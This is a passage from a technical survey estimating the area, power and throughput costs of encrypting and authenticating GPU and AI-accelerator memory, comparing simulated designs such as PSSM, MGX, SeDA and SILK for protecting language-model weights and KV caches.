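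Older engines would take up far more area. One listed by Zuo and colleagues handles 6.6 GB/s in 1.1 mm². Covering 8 TB/s would take about 1,200 of them and 1,330 mm², most of the B200's silicon, so "ruinously costly" was a fair description on those figures. The newer estimates are more convincing for a current GPU, because two separate gate counts and a finished layout all put the area at a small fraction of 1,330 mm².

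The power estimates are less certain. Xuan and colleagues' engine uses 1.3 picojoules per bit, more than twice Naskar's figure. Yet it appears to use a 128-bit key, judging by the 11 cycles its parallel counterpart takes, and a 128-bit key needs fewer rounds than Naskar's 256-bit key. Their data come from a 2017 thesis, and newer manufacturing processes use considerably less energy per operation. The table's figures are also for memory running constantly at its peak rate. The best decode software reaches 55–66% of that rate, and power would fall roughly in proportion.

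### Adding authentication

These figures cover encryption only. In AES-GCM, a circuit called GHASH computes the authentication tag by combining each 16 bytes of ciphertext with a running total and multiplying the result by a secret value. Xuan and colleagues, in their later paper on scheduling, report that this circuit has 9,700 gates. It takes 8 cycles and 82 picojoules per block. At 1 GHz, Blackwell would need 4,000 of these circuits. Their 39 million gates are about as many as in the 500 pipelined AES engines, so authentication roughly doubles the area. It also adds 41 W, half the power of the AES engines when both are estimated from the same kind of figures in that paper.

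AES-GCM also needs one extra AES operation for each tag. This adds 25% to the AES engines' work with a tag for every 64 bytes, and 3% with a tag for every 512 bytes.

Hua and colleagues report that, on a programmable chip, a ready-made core that encrypts and authenticates 8 Gbit/s used 16.3% as many logic cells as the whole neural network accelerator beside it. Reaching 8 TB/s would take 8,000 of these cores. However, we can infer little from this core about a dedicated circuit in a GPU. Logic takes up far more space on a programmable chip than in a dedicated circuit, and the core is slow even for a programmable chip, since Krishna and colleagues' AES design exceeded 100 Gbit/s on one.

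Ignoring the extra operation per tag, encryption and authentication together would draw about 124 W on Blackwell, based on Xuan and colleagues' figures. If authentication increases Naskar's figure by half, the total is 48 W. The B200 draws up to about 1,000 W, so these estimates are 5–12% of its power. For Rubin, the same calculations give 340 W with Xuan and colleagues' figures and 132 W with Naskar's. An extra 340 W would be hard to accommodate, but that estimate is based on decade-old circuits, and Rubin is made several process generations later.

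Reading HBM typically takes about 4 picojoules per bit, or 256 W at 8 TB/s. Encryption alone would add 13% to that using Naskar's figure and 32% using Xuan and colleagues'. Naskar reports a much smaller share because the paper compares the encryption engine with ordinary memory, which uses about 15 picojoules per bit.

The encryption engines draw the most power during decode, when memory is busiest. The arithmetic units are mostly idle then, which leaves some of the GPU's power budget free. During prefill and training, the arithmetic units use more power, but the engines use less because less data moves per second.

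### The estimate of 11% for an H100

In *Part II* of a report on hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimated how many operations encryption and authentication would take. They counted AES with a 256-bit key as 14 rounds of four operations, or roughly 50 operations per byte, and added half as many for authentication. At 75 operations per byte, protecting 3 TB/s of HBM traffic takes 225 trillion operations per second, which is 11% of the 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations that an H100 can perform each second. For the 900 GB/s that pass over NVLink, the share is 3%. The same method gives 13% for a B200's HBM.

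Petrie and Aarne use this order-of-magnitude estimate as a guide to energy and space as well as computing power. They acknowledge that it might overstate what dedicated circuits need, and it probably does. The H100's peak rate is measured in multiplications and additions, and an 8-bit multiplier takes hundreds of gates. Most steps in AES are simpler. XORing two bytes takes eight gates, and rearranging bytes takes only wires. A dedicated circuit also uses no energy fetching instructions.

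An H100 draws up to 700 W, and 11% of that is 77 W. As a rough check based on the earlier figures, Naskar's engine would draw 18 W at 3 TB/s with 50% added for authentication, or 2.6% of the H100's maximum. Xuan and colleagues' circuits would draw 46 W at the same rate, or 6.6%.

If the GPU had to encrypt its memory in software, 11% would probably be too low. Petrie and Aarne mention this option, in which GPU programs would decrypt data after reading it and encrypt it before writing it back. Most of the H100's 8-bit operations come from units that can only multiply matrices, so AES would have to run on its slower general-purpose cores. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core, even with special instructions for AES, reached only about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. Keeping up with Blackwell's HBM would take about 576 such cores.

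### The claim that encrypting HBM would be prohibitive

Jain and colleagues make this claim in the background section of *CloakLM* while explaining why confidential computing leaves HBM in plaintext. They give no measurement, simulation or citation for how much encryption would slow the GPU's access to the weights.

Jain and colleagues tested a different defence, *CloakLM*, which is software that scatters a model's weights around GPU memory so that someone who copies the memory can't easily reassemble the model. They found no measurable slowdown. They explain that delays to individual reads matter mainly when a program makes small requests one after another, while language models make many large requests in parallel and are limited by bandwidth. The same reasoning suggests that a pipelined cipher's delay of a few nanoseconds would do little harm. The claim would hold for a GPU with too few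 engines, like the one that Zuo and colleagues simulated.

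## Simulations of GPUs with general-purpose memory protection

With enough encryption engines on the chip, most of the slowdown from protecting memory should come from metadata traffic. The calculations so far mostly assume that a GPU fetches each tag once and uses every byte it fetches. Researchers have tested less regular memory access by adding memory protection to simulated GPUs, starting from designs made for CPUs. Nearly all of this work comes from two groups, at North Carolina State University and KAIST in South Korea. They ran programs such as physics simulations, graph searches and image filters, but no language models.

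### A CPU design on a GPU

Yuan, Yudha and colleagues simulated a GPU based on NVIDIA's Volta generation in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*. The GPU has 80 processor cores, 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and 32 memory partitions, each with its own controller. The protection covers 4 GB. Every 128-byte line of data has an 8-byte tag and a 7-bit version number, each group of 128 lines shares a longer version number, and an integrity tree covers all the version numbers. This metadata takes up 290 MB, or 7.1% of the data's size. A memory-bound program that read all the data once and in order would lose 6.6% of its throughput, according to the formula for throughput loss.

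The simulated loss was ten times as large. Across 14 programs, instructions completed per clock cycle fell by 65.9% on average, so a typical program took almost three times as long. For lbm, a fluid simulation, they fell by 91%.

Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause of the slowdown by idealising one part of the design at a time. Reducing the delay of encryption and tag checking to zero barely helped. Perfect metadata caches, which always hold the tag, version number or tree node that the chip needs, brought performance close to that of the unprotected GPU. The caches in the actual design held only 2 KB per partition for each type of metadata, or 192 KB in all. Reads of tags made up 25.6% of all memory requests, and reads of version numbers another 21.8%. This traffic slowed only the programs that needed the memory bandwidth. In three programs that used less than 2% of that bandwidth,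 metadata accounted for 63–75% of requests but had almost no effect on speed.

Some of the requests were duplicates. The GPU's main cache fetches data in 32-byte pieces, so reading a 128-byte line produces four requests in quick succession, all of which need the same block of tags. If that block hasn't arrived by the second request, a simple controller fetches it again. These repeats made up 60–86% of misses in the metadata caches, depending on the type of metadata. A small table of outstanding requests prevents them, and Yuan and colleagues chose 64 entries per cache.

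Larger metadata caches also helped, but even with 6 MB of them, as much as the GPU's main cache, the average performance loss was still 46%. Cutting the number of AES engines from 64 to 32 made little difference to most programs, because metadata traffic limited their speed before encryption did.

### Encryption without integrity checking

The same study simulated different combinations of protection. The table compares counter mode with direct encryption, the family that includes AES-XTS.

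| Protection | Average throughput loss |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption, 40-cycle delay | 1.3% |
| Direct encryption, 160-cycle delay | 5.9% |
| Direct encryption and tags | 42.7% |
| Direct encryption, tags and tree | 71.9% |
| Counter mode | 33.1% |
| Counter mode and tree | 43.9% |
| Counter mode, tags and tree | 63.5% |

Direct encryption adds no metadata, so it slows programs only by delaying memory access. A GPU core hides most of this delay by switching to another group of threads when one waits for memory. But three of the 14 programs lost more than 10% of their performance at the longest delay, 160 cycles, one of them because it had too few threads to cover the wait. Real encryption engines should be faster. At the simulated clock speeds, 160 cycles take more than 140 nanoseconds, whereas data passes through the AES core in *Design Conductor 2.0* in about 19 nanoseconds.

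A language model also has plenty of parallel reads to cover the delay, except at the start of each operation, when the GPU has no other work to switch to. If a decode step runs 1,000 operations in sequence and each starts 40 cycles late, the total delay is about 35 microseconds, or 0.4% of the 8.75 ms step in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Counter mode hides the cipher's delay but has to fetch version numbers, and on a GPU those fetches hurt performance more than hiding the delay helps. It reduced performance by 33% before any integrity checking was added. It also needs the integrity tree even if secrecy is the only goal, because an attacker who can alter the version numbers may be able to make the chip reuse an encryption pad.

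Integrity checking reduced performance substantially in both modes. The tree slowed direct encryption more because it had to cover the tags, which take up eight times as much memory as the version numbers. The simulated GPU passes data to its cores before a check finishes and raises an alarm later if the check fails, so none of these losses come from waiting for checks.

### One copy of the metadata

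Part of the loss came from how GPUs spread data over their memory partitions. A GPU places neighbouring 256-byte pieces in different partitions so that all the controllers share the load. A 128-byte block of version numbers covers 16 KB of neighbouring data, but only about 512 bytes of it are in any one partition. Each partition therefore fetches its own copy of the block and uses only a small part of it. For data read in order, version numbers add 25% to the traffic instead of 0.8%.

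In *PSSM*, Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021) removed the duplication by grouping metadata according to each line's position within its partition. Each partition then has its own version numbers and tree, with the tree's root in the partition's controller. They also rearranged the version numbers into 32-byte pieces that the chip can use separately. On the same model of GPU, these changes and a different tag layout reduced the average loss across 16 programs from 59.2% to 16.8%. With counter-mode encryption and no integrity checking, the loss fell from 29.5% to 5.2%.

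Tags caused most of the remaining loss, and their layout made a large difference. The table compares the simulated losses with those the formula gives for tags alone.

| Tag layout | Tags as a share of data | Loss by formula, tags only | Simulated loss, all metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes per 32 bytes | 25% | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 bytes per 32 bytes | 12.5% | 11.1% | 31.1% |
| 8 bytes per 128 bytes | 6.25% | 5.9% | 19.1% |
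| 4 bytes per 128 bytes | 3.1% | 3.0% | 16.8% |

The simulated losses are higher partly because the simulations include version numbers and the tree. Irregular programs also use only some of the tags they fetch. With one tag per 128 bytes, the GPU must read a whole line even if the program needs only 32 bytes, but this slowed the programs less than fetching four times as many tags.

A 4-byte tag gives a forged line a 1 in 4 billion chance of passing the integrity check. Yuan and colleagues considered this enough for a GPU, which would reboot after a failed check. In their next paper, they argued that tags need at least 50 bits, so the 19.1% loss with 8-byte tags is the better figure for *PSSM*.

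### Data that rarely changes

Many GPU programs copy their input from the CPU once and then only read it, or rewrite every part of an array the same number of times, so large stretches of memory share the same version number. In *Common Counters*, Na, Lee and colleagues designed a chip that looks for such stretches after each copy from the CPU and each completed GPU operation. If all the version numbers in a 128 KB segment match, the chip records a 4-bit pointer to one of 15 common values stored on the die. A 128-byte block of pointers covers 32 MB of data, compared with 16 KB for a block of ordinary version numbers, so a 1 KB cache of pointers rarely misses. The search took less than 0.4% of running time in the six programs for which the paper reports it.

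Na and colleagues simulated a GPU based on NVIDIA's TITAN X, a Pascal-generation card, running 28 programs. The average performance loss was 2.9% if tags travelled in the error-correction bits, as in *SYNERGY*, and 13.9% if the GPU fetched them separately. The lower figure doesn't fit the card they modelled, because its GDDR memory sits outside the GPU's package and has no spare chip for error-correction bits.

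*Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs*, by Yuan, Awad and colleagues, quotes NVIDIA's programming guide on GDDR error correction. With error correction on, the check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, and fetching them reduces effective bandwidth by about 20%. The formula would predict a loss of only 5.9%. The GPU has to fetch tags along with the data too, so this result from real hardware suggests that byte counts can also understate the loss from tags.

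Yuan and colleagues also simulated *Common Counters*, on a GPU based on NVIDIA's Turing generation with 336 GB/s of bandwidth. They found an average performance loss of 49.4%, compared with the 13.9% that Na and colleagues reported. One reason is that they ran only memory-intensive programs, while the earlier average included many programs that rarely wait for memory. They also modelled the duplication of metadata across partitions, which *Common Counters* doesn't address. On this GPU, the unmodified CPU design lost 53.9% and *PSSM* lost 18.6%.

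Their own design adapts the protection to the data. When a program copies data to the GPU, the chip marks each 16 KB region of the data as read-only. All read-only regions share one version number stored on the chip, so they need no version numbers in memory and no tree. The first write to a region returns it to ordinary protection. If the CPU later loads new data into the same region and marks it as read-only again, the shared number must increase, or an attacker could replay the old data.

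A second detector looks for 4 KB chunks that the program reads in full. For these, the chip fetches one 8-byte tag per chunk instead of one per 128-byte line. A wrong prediction never causes the chip to accept altered data, but it can force the chip to fetch more tags or reread the whole chunk. The predictions were right 89% of the time for read-only regions and 83% for chunks read in full.

These changes reduced the average loss to 8.1%. Energy per instruction was 6% higher than on the unprotected GPU, compared with 115% higher for the unmodified CPU design. Those figures don't include the energy used by the encryption and tag-checking circuits.

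Yuan and colleagues report both traffic and speed, which allows a rough test of the formula.

| Design | Extra traffic | Loss by formula | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CPU design | 189% | 65% | 53.9% |
| *PSSM* | 17.1% | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Adaptive protection | 5.95% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The formula overstates the first loss, probably because some of the programs are memory-bound for only part of their running time. It understates the other two by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Averages over very different programs can't match the formula exactly, but extra requests may also slow memory by disturbing the order in which it serves data, an effect that counting bytes doesn't capture.

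### Checking values instead of tags

In *Plutus*, Abdullah, Zhou and Awad tried to avoid reading most tags. If an attacker alters data encrypted with AES-XTS, the affected 16-byte block decrypts to random values. Programs often reuse the same values, so familiar values suggest that nobody has altered the data. The chip keeps 256 recently seen 32-bit values for each partition and compares the first 28 bits of each with the decrypted values. It accepts a 16-byte block without reading its tag if at least three of the block's four values match.

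A random value matches with probability 256/2²⁸, or 2⁻²⁰. There are four ways to choose three values out of four, so an altered block passes with a probability of about 4 × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁸. This is stricter than the 56-bit tag in Intel's SGX. An integrity tree still guards against replay.

*Plutus* also uses a compact set of 3-bit version numbers for data that rarely changes, and it fetches all metadata in 32-byte blocks instead of 128-byte ones. The smaller blocks helped most, raising speed by 10.6% on average over *PSSM*. The value check added 4.9% and the compact version numbers 2.1% when tested separately. Abdullah and colleagues report a combined gain of 16.9% in their results but 11.65% in their conclusion.

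*Plutus* uses a version of *PSSM* with an 8-byte tag for every 32 bytes, the layout that lost 42% in the table above. If that version lost as much on the programs tested in *Plutus*, the *Plutus* design would still lose about a third of the GPU's throughput, so its gain over *PSSM* would not make it faster than the adaptive design.

The value check would probably not help a language model much. With 8-bit weights, a 32-bit value holds four neighbouring weights, so it would match only if almost exactly the same combination had appeared recently. That is rare except in models where many weights are zero.

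*Unified Memory Protection with Multi-granular MAC and Integrity Tree for Heterogeneous Processors* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of data covered by each tag, as earlier work did, and extends this idea to the integrity tree. Combined with earlier techniques for splitting the tree, this cut running time by 21.1% compared with fixed-size protection. The design is for small devices in which a CPU, a GPU and a neural network accelerator share memory. Because the comparison is between two protected chips of this kind, it can't be used to estimate how much protection would slow a data-centre GPU.

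### Applying the results to language models

The large average losses mostly come from conditions that are absent in decode. In the first study, each simulation covered about 3.5 milliseconds of running time, less than half of one decode step in the 70-billion-parameter example. Many of the programs access scattered memory addresses or write heavily, and a fetched block of tags often covers data they never use. Decode reads tens of gigabytes of weights in long contiguous stretches and doesn't change them.

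The most similar program is fdtd2d, which simulates electromagnetic waves and uses over 90% of the memory bandwidth on the simulated Turing GPU. Of its memory accesses, 99.9% are to read-only data and 99.4% are to chunks that it reads in full. With the adaptive design, metadata added 0.78% to its memory traffic. The same percentage would add about 0.07 ms to the 8.75 ms it takes to read the language model's weights.

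That result depends on large tag blocks. With one 8-byte tag per 128 bytes, reading weights would lose at least 5.9%, and small caches could make it worse. If each of the 80 cores on the Volta model reads its own stretch of the weights, every partition serves 80 stretches at once, but its tag cache holds only 16 blocks. The chip would discard many tags before using them and have to fetch them again. If it fetches 32 bytes of tags for every 256 bytes of data, the extra traffic doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%, and the loss rises to 11.1%. Room for 80 blocks in every partition would prevent this and take only 320 KB across the chip.

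The detectors in the adaptive design would also have to be larger. Its read-only detector has 12,288 bits in total, so on a GPU with 183 GB of memory, about 900 regions of 16 KB would share each bit. A single write to the KV cache could then remove the read-only status of hundreds of regions of weights. One bit for every region would take 1.4 MB, and one for every 4 KB chunk another 5.6 MB, which is a noticeable but acceptable share of a data-centre GPU's cache. Software could avoid most of this extra storage by giving the chip the location of the weights. Accelerators that generate version numbers on the chip rely on similar knowledge of the program.

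The KV cache is harder to protect with little overhead than the weights, and it accounts for more than half of the traffic in the earlier example with a batch of 64. The server keeps adding to the cache, so its regions lose their read-only status and need version numbers and a tree. These add less than 1% to the cache traffic if the GPU reads in long runs. But tensor parallelism leaves 2 KiB pieces on each GPU in that example, so a 4 KB chunk may hold keys from two different requests. The GPU would then often have to use a tag for every 128 bytes instead of one per chunk, and the loss on that part of the traffic would be closer to 6%.

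All of these designs protect memory that an attacker can reach, but researchers disagree about whether that includes HBM. In their paper on adaptive protection, Yuan and colleagues treat HBM as safe if it is inside the GPU's package. *PSSM* points out that attackers can corrupt stacked memory without opening the package by using Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Abdullah and colleagues add that GPU makers buy memory stacks from other companies and may not want to depend on them for security.

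## Simulations of neural network accelerators with purpose-built protection

The adaptive GPU design has to predict which data is read-only and which chunks a program will read in full, but a neural network accelerator can avoid this. According to *TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, these chips usually have on-chip memory that software manages directly, instead of a cache that fills automatically. The software loads a large piece of data, computes on it and writes the result back, so the chip's reads and writes are known in advance. Several designs use this information to remove most of the metadata traffic. In simulations, they mostly add less than 5% to the running time, compared with 15–32% for general-purpose protection.

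### Using the schedule

In the final version of *MGX*, which Hua and colleagues published in 2022, a small trusted processor on the accelerator generates the version numbers. If a matrix multiplication builds up its output in two passes and its inputs have version n, every part of the output gets version n + 1 in the first pass and n + 2 in the second. The processor has to store only one number for the whole matrix, and 1 KB of memory is enough for a network with 127 layers. Because the version numbers stay on the chip, MGX needs no integrity tree.

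*MGX* also uses one tag for every 512 bytes of data instead of one for every 64. Hua and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. With version numbers on the chip but one tag for every 64 bytes, protection added 8% to inference time and 12% to training time. With one tag for every 512 bytes but version numbers in memory, it added 16% and 20%. With both changes, it added 3.2% and 4.7%.

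*TNPU* is for phone and car chips in which the accelerator shares memory with a CPU. A protected program on the CPU keeps one version number for each tensor (an array of numbers such as a weight matrix) or part of a tensor. The design still has a tag for every small block. Lee and colleagues found that it ran 10.0% faster than a tree-based design on a small accelerator and 7.5% faster on a large one. With three accelerators on the chip, the gains rose to 13.3% and 8.7%, because all three compete for the same metadata caches in the tree-based design.

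*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) also lets the user turn off integrity checking. A CPU needs integrity checks even if secrecy is the only goal, since an attacker who alters a program could make it send out secrets. GuardNN's accelerator has no instruction that outputs private data unencrypted, so tampering can corrupt an answer but can't reveal the weights or the user's input. Because version numbers stay on the chip, encryption without integrity tags adds no metadata traffic.

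### Simulated overhead

The table gives the added running time for three of these designs. A 24% increase in running time reduces throughput by 19%. The bandwidths for *MGX* follow from the type and number of memory channels.

| Design | Accelerator and bandwidth | Workloads | Data per tag | General-purpose protection | New scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MGX*, 2020 | Programmable chip, 21 GB/s | 4 image models | 1 KB | 15% inference, 24% training | Under 1% |
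| *MGX*, 2022 | Server chip, 77 GB/s; phone chip, 19 GB/s | 4 image models, a language model (BERT), a recommendation model | Mostly 512 bytes | 24% server, 32% phone | 3.2% inference, 4.7% training |
| *GuardNN* | Server chip, 34 GB/s in the original | 9 models for images, text, speech and recommendation | 512 bytes | 25% inference, 29% training | 1% or 5% inference, 1% or 7% training |
| *SeDA* | Server chip, 20 GB/s; phone chip, 10 GB/s | 13 models, including one transformer | One layer | 22% server, 21% phone | Under 1% |

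All the server chips are based on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and the phone chips are based on a Samsung design. BERT, from 2018, processes text but doesn't generate it, so none of these workloads includes decode.

Each *GuardNN* cell has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives the average overhead as 1.05% for inference and 1.07% for training. But a table lists the running time for one image model as 1.05 times the unprotected time, which the text describes as 5% overhead. The averages are probably ratios too, which would make the overheads 5% and 7%.

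On the same reading, encryption alone added 4% to inference and 5% to training, so tags added only one or two percentage points. Hua and colleagues also built an encryption-only version on a programmable chip and measured an overhead of at most 3.1%. This overhead arose mainly because three AES engines couldn't quite keep up with the accelerator. A fourth engine would reduce it to 1.9%.

Training has a higher overhead than inference in these simulations. It moves more data, and under general-purpose protection the metadata caches discard more entries before the chip can reuse them. But neither version of *MGX* simulates the weight update, which takes little of the time in large-scale training.

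### Different results for the same scheme

The 20–30% range for general-purpose protection comes from the introduction to the 2020 version of *MGX*, but the paper's own results show a lower overhead for inference, at 15%. Hua and colleagues note that this overhead depends on the accelerator's memory bandwidth. It was significantly higher with a single memory channel, and it fell with four channels because arithmetic speed became the limit for more layers.

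Estimates of *MGX*'s overhead also vary. *SeDA* simulated it on different chips and estimated the inference overhead at 4.3% on the server chip and 2.9% on the phone chip with 512-byte tag blocks, and 11% on both with 64-byte blocks.

The two groups differ more on memory traffic. One 8-byte tag per 512 bytes adds 1.6% to traffic if the accelerator uses all the data it fetches, and the 2022 version of *MGX* reports an average increase of 2.4% for inference. On the server chip, *SeDA* reports an increase of 12.5% with 64-byte blocks and a reduction of 3.59% with the larger blocks. If the reduction is in percentage points, about 8.9% remains. The 2026 paper on hardware-software co-design by Xuan and colleagues, which extends *SeDA*, supports this reading because its figure for extra memory-access energy is also 8.9%.

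The likely reason is waste, since *SeDA* appears to apply 512-byte blocks everywhere, even where they don't line up with the pieces of data that the accelerator reads. *MGX* would choose a block size that fits those pieces. The test may therefore overstate the overhead of *MGX* as designed, although it shows what could happen when the sizes don't match.

*SeDA* also tested general-purpose protection with 512-byte blocks, which reduced the overhead from 22% to 8.5% on the server chip and from 21% to 5.8% on the phone chip. A designer could therefore avoid more than half of the overhead without generating version numbers on the chip.

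### One tag for a whole layer

A chip can cover a whole layer with a single tag by computing a tag for each block and XORing them all together. *Seculator*, later published as *Securator*, works this way. The order of the blocks doesn't affect a plain XOR, so an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the combined tag. *SeDA* prevents this by including each block's position in its tag.

With this method, *SeDA* added only 0.12% to memory traffic on the server chip and 0.03% on the phone chip. The extension by Xuan and colleagues repeats *SeDA*'s timing results and adds energy figures. Their scheme increased the energy for memory access by less than 1.6%, compared with 30.8% for general-purpose protection on the server chip.

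The chip can't verify any part of a layer until it has read the whole layer. For a dense language model, this delay would be short. In the example 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, a decode step reads each layer's weights in about 0.11 milliseconds. The server could hold back each new token until the last layer passes its check, which would barely delay the user.

Two related designs deal with how the accelerator divides its data. SecureLoop (2023) searches for a schedule and tag block sizes together, and *SeDA* uses its search. TensorTEE (2024) is for work shared by a CPU and an accelerator, which usually protect memory in blocks of different sizes. This difference makes it harder to pass protected data between them. According to Xuan and colleagues, TensorTEE uses the tensor as a common unit for both. A common unit matters most when training moves large tensors between the accelerator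 and the CPU's memory.

### Checks inside a language model's weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates protection for decode. It avoids most tag traffic by hiding the checks inside the weights. This works for quantized models, whose weights are rounded to a few bits each (usually 4 in these tests), because changing the lowest bit of a few weights does little harm if the others compensate.

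Each check covers 256 bytes, which hold 512 weights of 4 bits. The method has four steps:

1. Software computes a 36-bit target from a secret key, the upper bits of these weights and the blocks before them.
2. It flips the lowest bits of some of the weights so that a secret formula, applied to all 512 lowest bits, gives the target. It chooses flips that affect the model least.
3. It adjusts later weights to make up for the error.
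4. When the accelerator reads the block, it computes the target again and checks that the lowest bits still match.

Each target depends on earlier blocks, so altering one block also disrupts the checks that follow. Every 8 KiB ends with an ordinary 16-byte tag. These tags are the only extra data and add 0.2% to the size of the weights. The chip starts computing on a block once that block and the next have passed their checks, but it holds back the results until the closing tag matches. An altered block has at most about a 1 in a billion chance of entering the computation, and a far smaller chance of affecting anything that leaves the chip.

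The KV cache needs a different method because the server creates it while running. The 8-bit format in the tests has two codes for zero, so each zero can carry one check bit without changing any value. If a block has too few zeros, the chip overwrites the lowest bits of the values that matter least. In 8-bit caches, about 85% of the check bits had to go in these low bits.

The checks had little effect on accuracy. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average for the 4-bit models. For TinyLlama, a small open model, it rose by 0.07%, compared with 29.5% when the checks always overwrote the same bits. Checks in the 8-bit KV cache lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

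Qi and colleagues compared *SILK* with several tag layouts in a detailed simulation of a small accelerator. The table shows the added time for reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and for attention with a KV cache. In the two-level layouts, a 4-byte tag on each small block lets computation start early, and a 16-byte tag covers every 32 blocks.

| Layout | Extra weight traffic | Weights, 4 bytes per cycle | Weights, 16 bytes per cycle | Attention, 4 bytes per cycle |
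|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SILK* | 0.2% | 0.41% | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| Two-level tags, 256-byte blocks | 1.76% | 1.95% | 2.74% | 2.65% |
| Two-level tags, 512-byte blocks | 0.88% | 1.19% | 2.01% | 2.65% |
| 8 bytes per 256 bytes | 3.1% | 3.29% | 14.90% | 3.78% |
| 8 bytes per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 1.76% | 7.53% | 2.30% |
| 16 bytes per 8 KiB, checked after use | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.58% | 1.12% |

At 4 bytes per cycle, the added time for weights is within about 0.3 percentage points of the extra traffic in every row. The traffic formula therefore works well for a language model's weights, which the chip reads in order, but it was less accurate for the irregular GPU programs. *MGX* also uses a layout with one 8-byte tag per 512 bytes. The overhead of that layout here is about half the average that *MGX* reports for its mix of models.

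The formula fails for two of the layouts at 16 bytes per cycle, where the overhead rises to 7.5% and 14.9%. The checking circuit is the likely cause. It processes 32 bytes at a time, so finishing a separate tag for every 256 bytes could add one step to every eight, or 12.5%. The circuit has enough spare time for the extra step only when memory is slow. An accelerator with HBM would therefore need checking circuits with spare capacity, as well as enough AES engines.

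### What SILK costs and leaves out

*SILK*'s checking logic takes up 28% more area than the two-level scheme's with 256-byte blocks. With its memory included, the checking logic is a quarter of the size of the accelerator, though that accelerator is tiny. Qi and colleagues also measured energy multiplied by running time. At 4 bytes per cycle, *SILK* increased this product by 2.9% with ordinary memory, compared with 5.6% for the two-level scheme. With HBM, the increases were 9.2% and 10.9%. Moving data takes less energy in HBM, so avoiding tag traffic saves less and the checking logic accounts for more of the total.

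*SILK* protects integrity but doesn't encrypt anything, so someone who copies the memory can read the weights. Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. A developer could add direct encryption such as AES-XTS without adding memory traffic, but the figures above don't include the encryption circuits.

Each key also needs its own version of the weights, and preparing each version takes about twice as long as ordinary quantization. A developer with thousands of accelerators would have to prepare thousands of versions or share a key among many chips.

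The last row of the table shows a simpler option that may suit large chips. Using one ordinary tag for every 8 KiB added 0.25% to the time for reading weights and left the weights unchanged. This version computes on data before checking it, as *SeDA*, Securator and TensorTEE do. Checking first would need a 32 KiB buffer for each data stream, compared with 1–2.5 KiB for *SILK*. That is a serious burden for a small accelerator, but a data-centre GPU could use 4 MB to buffer 128 streams, one for each memory channel on Blackwell.

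### Scattered reads

Large tag blocks caused longer delays when the chip had to look up an address. Serving software keeps a table of where each page of the KV cache is stored. The chip must check this table before using it, because a false address could make it send the wrong request to memory. With one tag per 8 KiB, the chip has to read the whole 8 KiB block before it can request the first page.

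Qi and colleagues modelled these lookups and included them in the attention results. At 4 bytes per cycle, the lookups added 6.07 percentage points to the overhead with one tag per 8 KiB, for a total of 7.2%, and 0.41 points with *SILK*, for a total of 0.56%. The 8-byte and two-level tags on small blocks fell between these two, with the lookups adding at most 0.52 points.

The penalty should be much smaller for a large model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one layer's cache for a sequence of 8,192 tokens is 16.8 MB, so reading an extra 8 KiB to check the page table adds about 0.05%. The tests used at most 4,000 tokens and a model with a far smaller cache per token, so the same 8 KiB was a larger share of the data read. A designer could also avoid the problem by using small tag blocks for page tables and large ones for everything else.

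*SILK* is inefficient for scattered reads because the chip has to start from the beginning of an 8 KiB segment to check any block of weights in it. Reading 512 bytes from a random location therefore moved 8.7 times as much data as the program needed. For the KV cache, the chain of checks starts at the first token of the sequence. This suits ordinary attention, which reads the whole cache, but could cancel the savings from sparse attention.

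### From small accelerators to frontier models

The simulated accelerators have far less memory bandwidth than a frontier developer's hardware. The highest bandwidth in the first table is 77 GB/s, about 1% of the B200's 8 TB/s. If the accelerator in *SILK* runs at 600 MHz, the speed at which Qi and colleagues tested the checking logic, its bandwidth ranges from 2.4 to 9.6 GB/s.

The percentage overhead depends mainly on whether memory or arithmetic limits speed, so the simulated server chips' low bandwidth doesn't by itself make the percentages too low. The server chip in *SeDA* can perform about 6,600 operations for every byte it reads, and the one in the 2022 version of *MGX* about 1,200, compared with about 560 for a B200. A given program is therefore more likely to be memory-bound on the simulated chips. Decode for a single request is memory-bound on all of them.

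The checking hardware would have to grow with the bandwidth. Each 8 KiB segment in *SILK* has its own chain of checks, so many circuits could work in parallel. At 8 bytes per cycle, one circuit handles 4.8 GB/s, and a B200 would need about 1,700 of them. Their logic would occupy about 43 mm², or nearly 3% of the chip's silicon, and draw about 9 W. This estimate excludes buffers and the extra wiring. The simulations provide little evidence of how tag reads would affect the order of requests across more than 100 memory channels, since none of the chips in the first table has more than four channels.

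The use of small models is less of a problem for the results on weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B takes up about 0.25 GB at 4 bits per weight, far too much for the accelerator's on-chip memory, so the chip has to stream the weights as a large GPU does. In tests on single layers from four language models, the results agreed to within 0.25 percentage points.

The tests also schedule work differently from frontier deployments. *SILK* generates one token per step, whereas a busy server decodes many requests together and changes the batch as requests arrive and finish. None of the models named in these tests is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Many frontier models have this structure, and the server can't determine which experts a token needs until it processes that token.

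On-chip version numbers can work for a model that reads only the experts it chooses in each layer. *MGX* needs a new version number whenever the chip writes to an address again, but Hua and colleagues point out that it doesn't need a fixed pattern of reads. Choosing different experts changes only what the chip reads, so all the experts can share one version number. Each expert's matrices are also large enough for large tag blocks. One tag for each expert would work, but one tag for a whole layer would not, because the chip never reads the whole layer.

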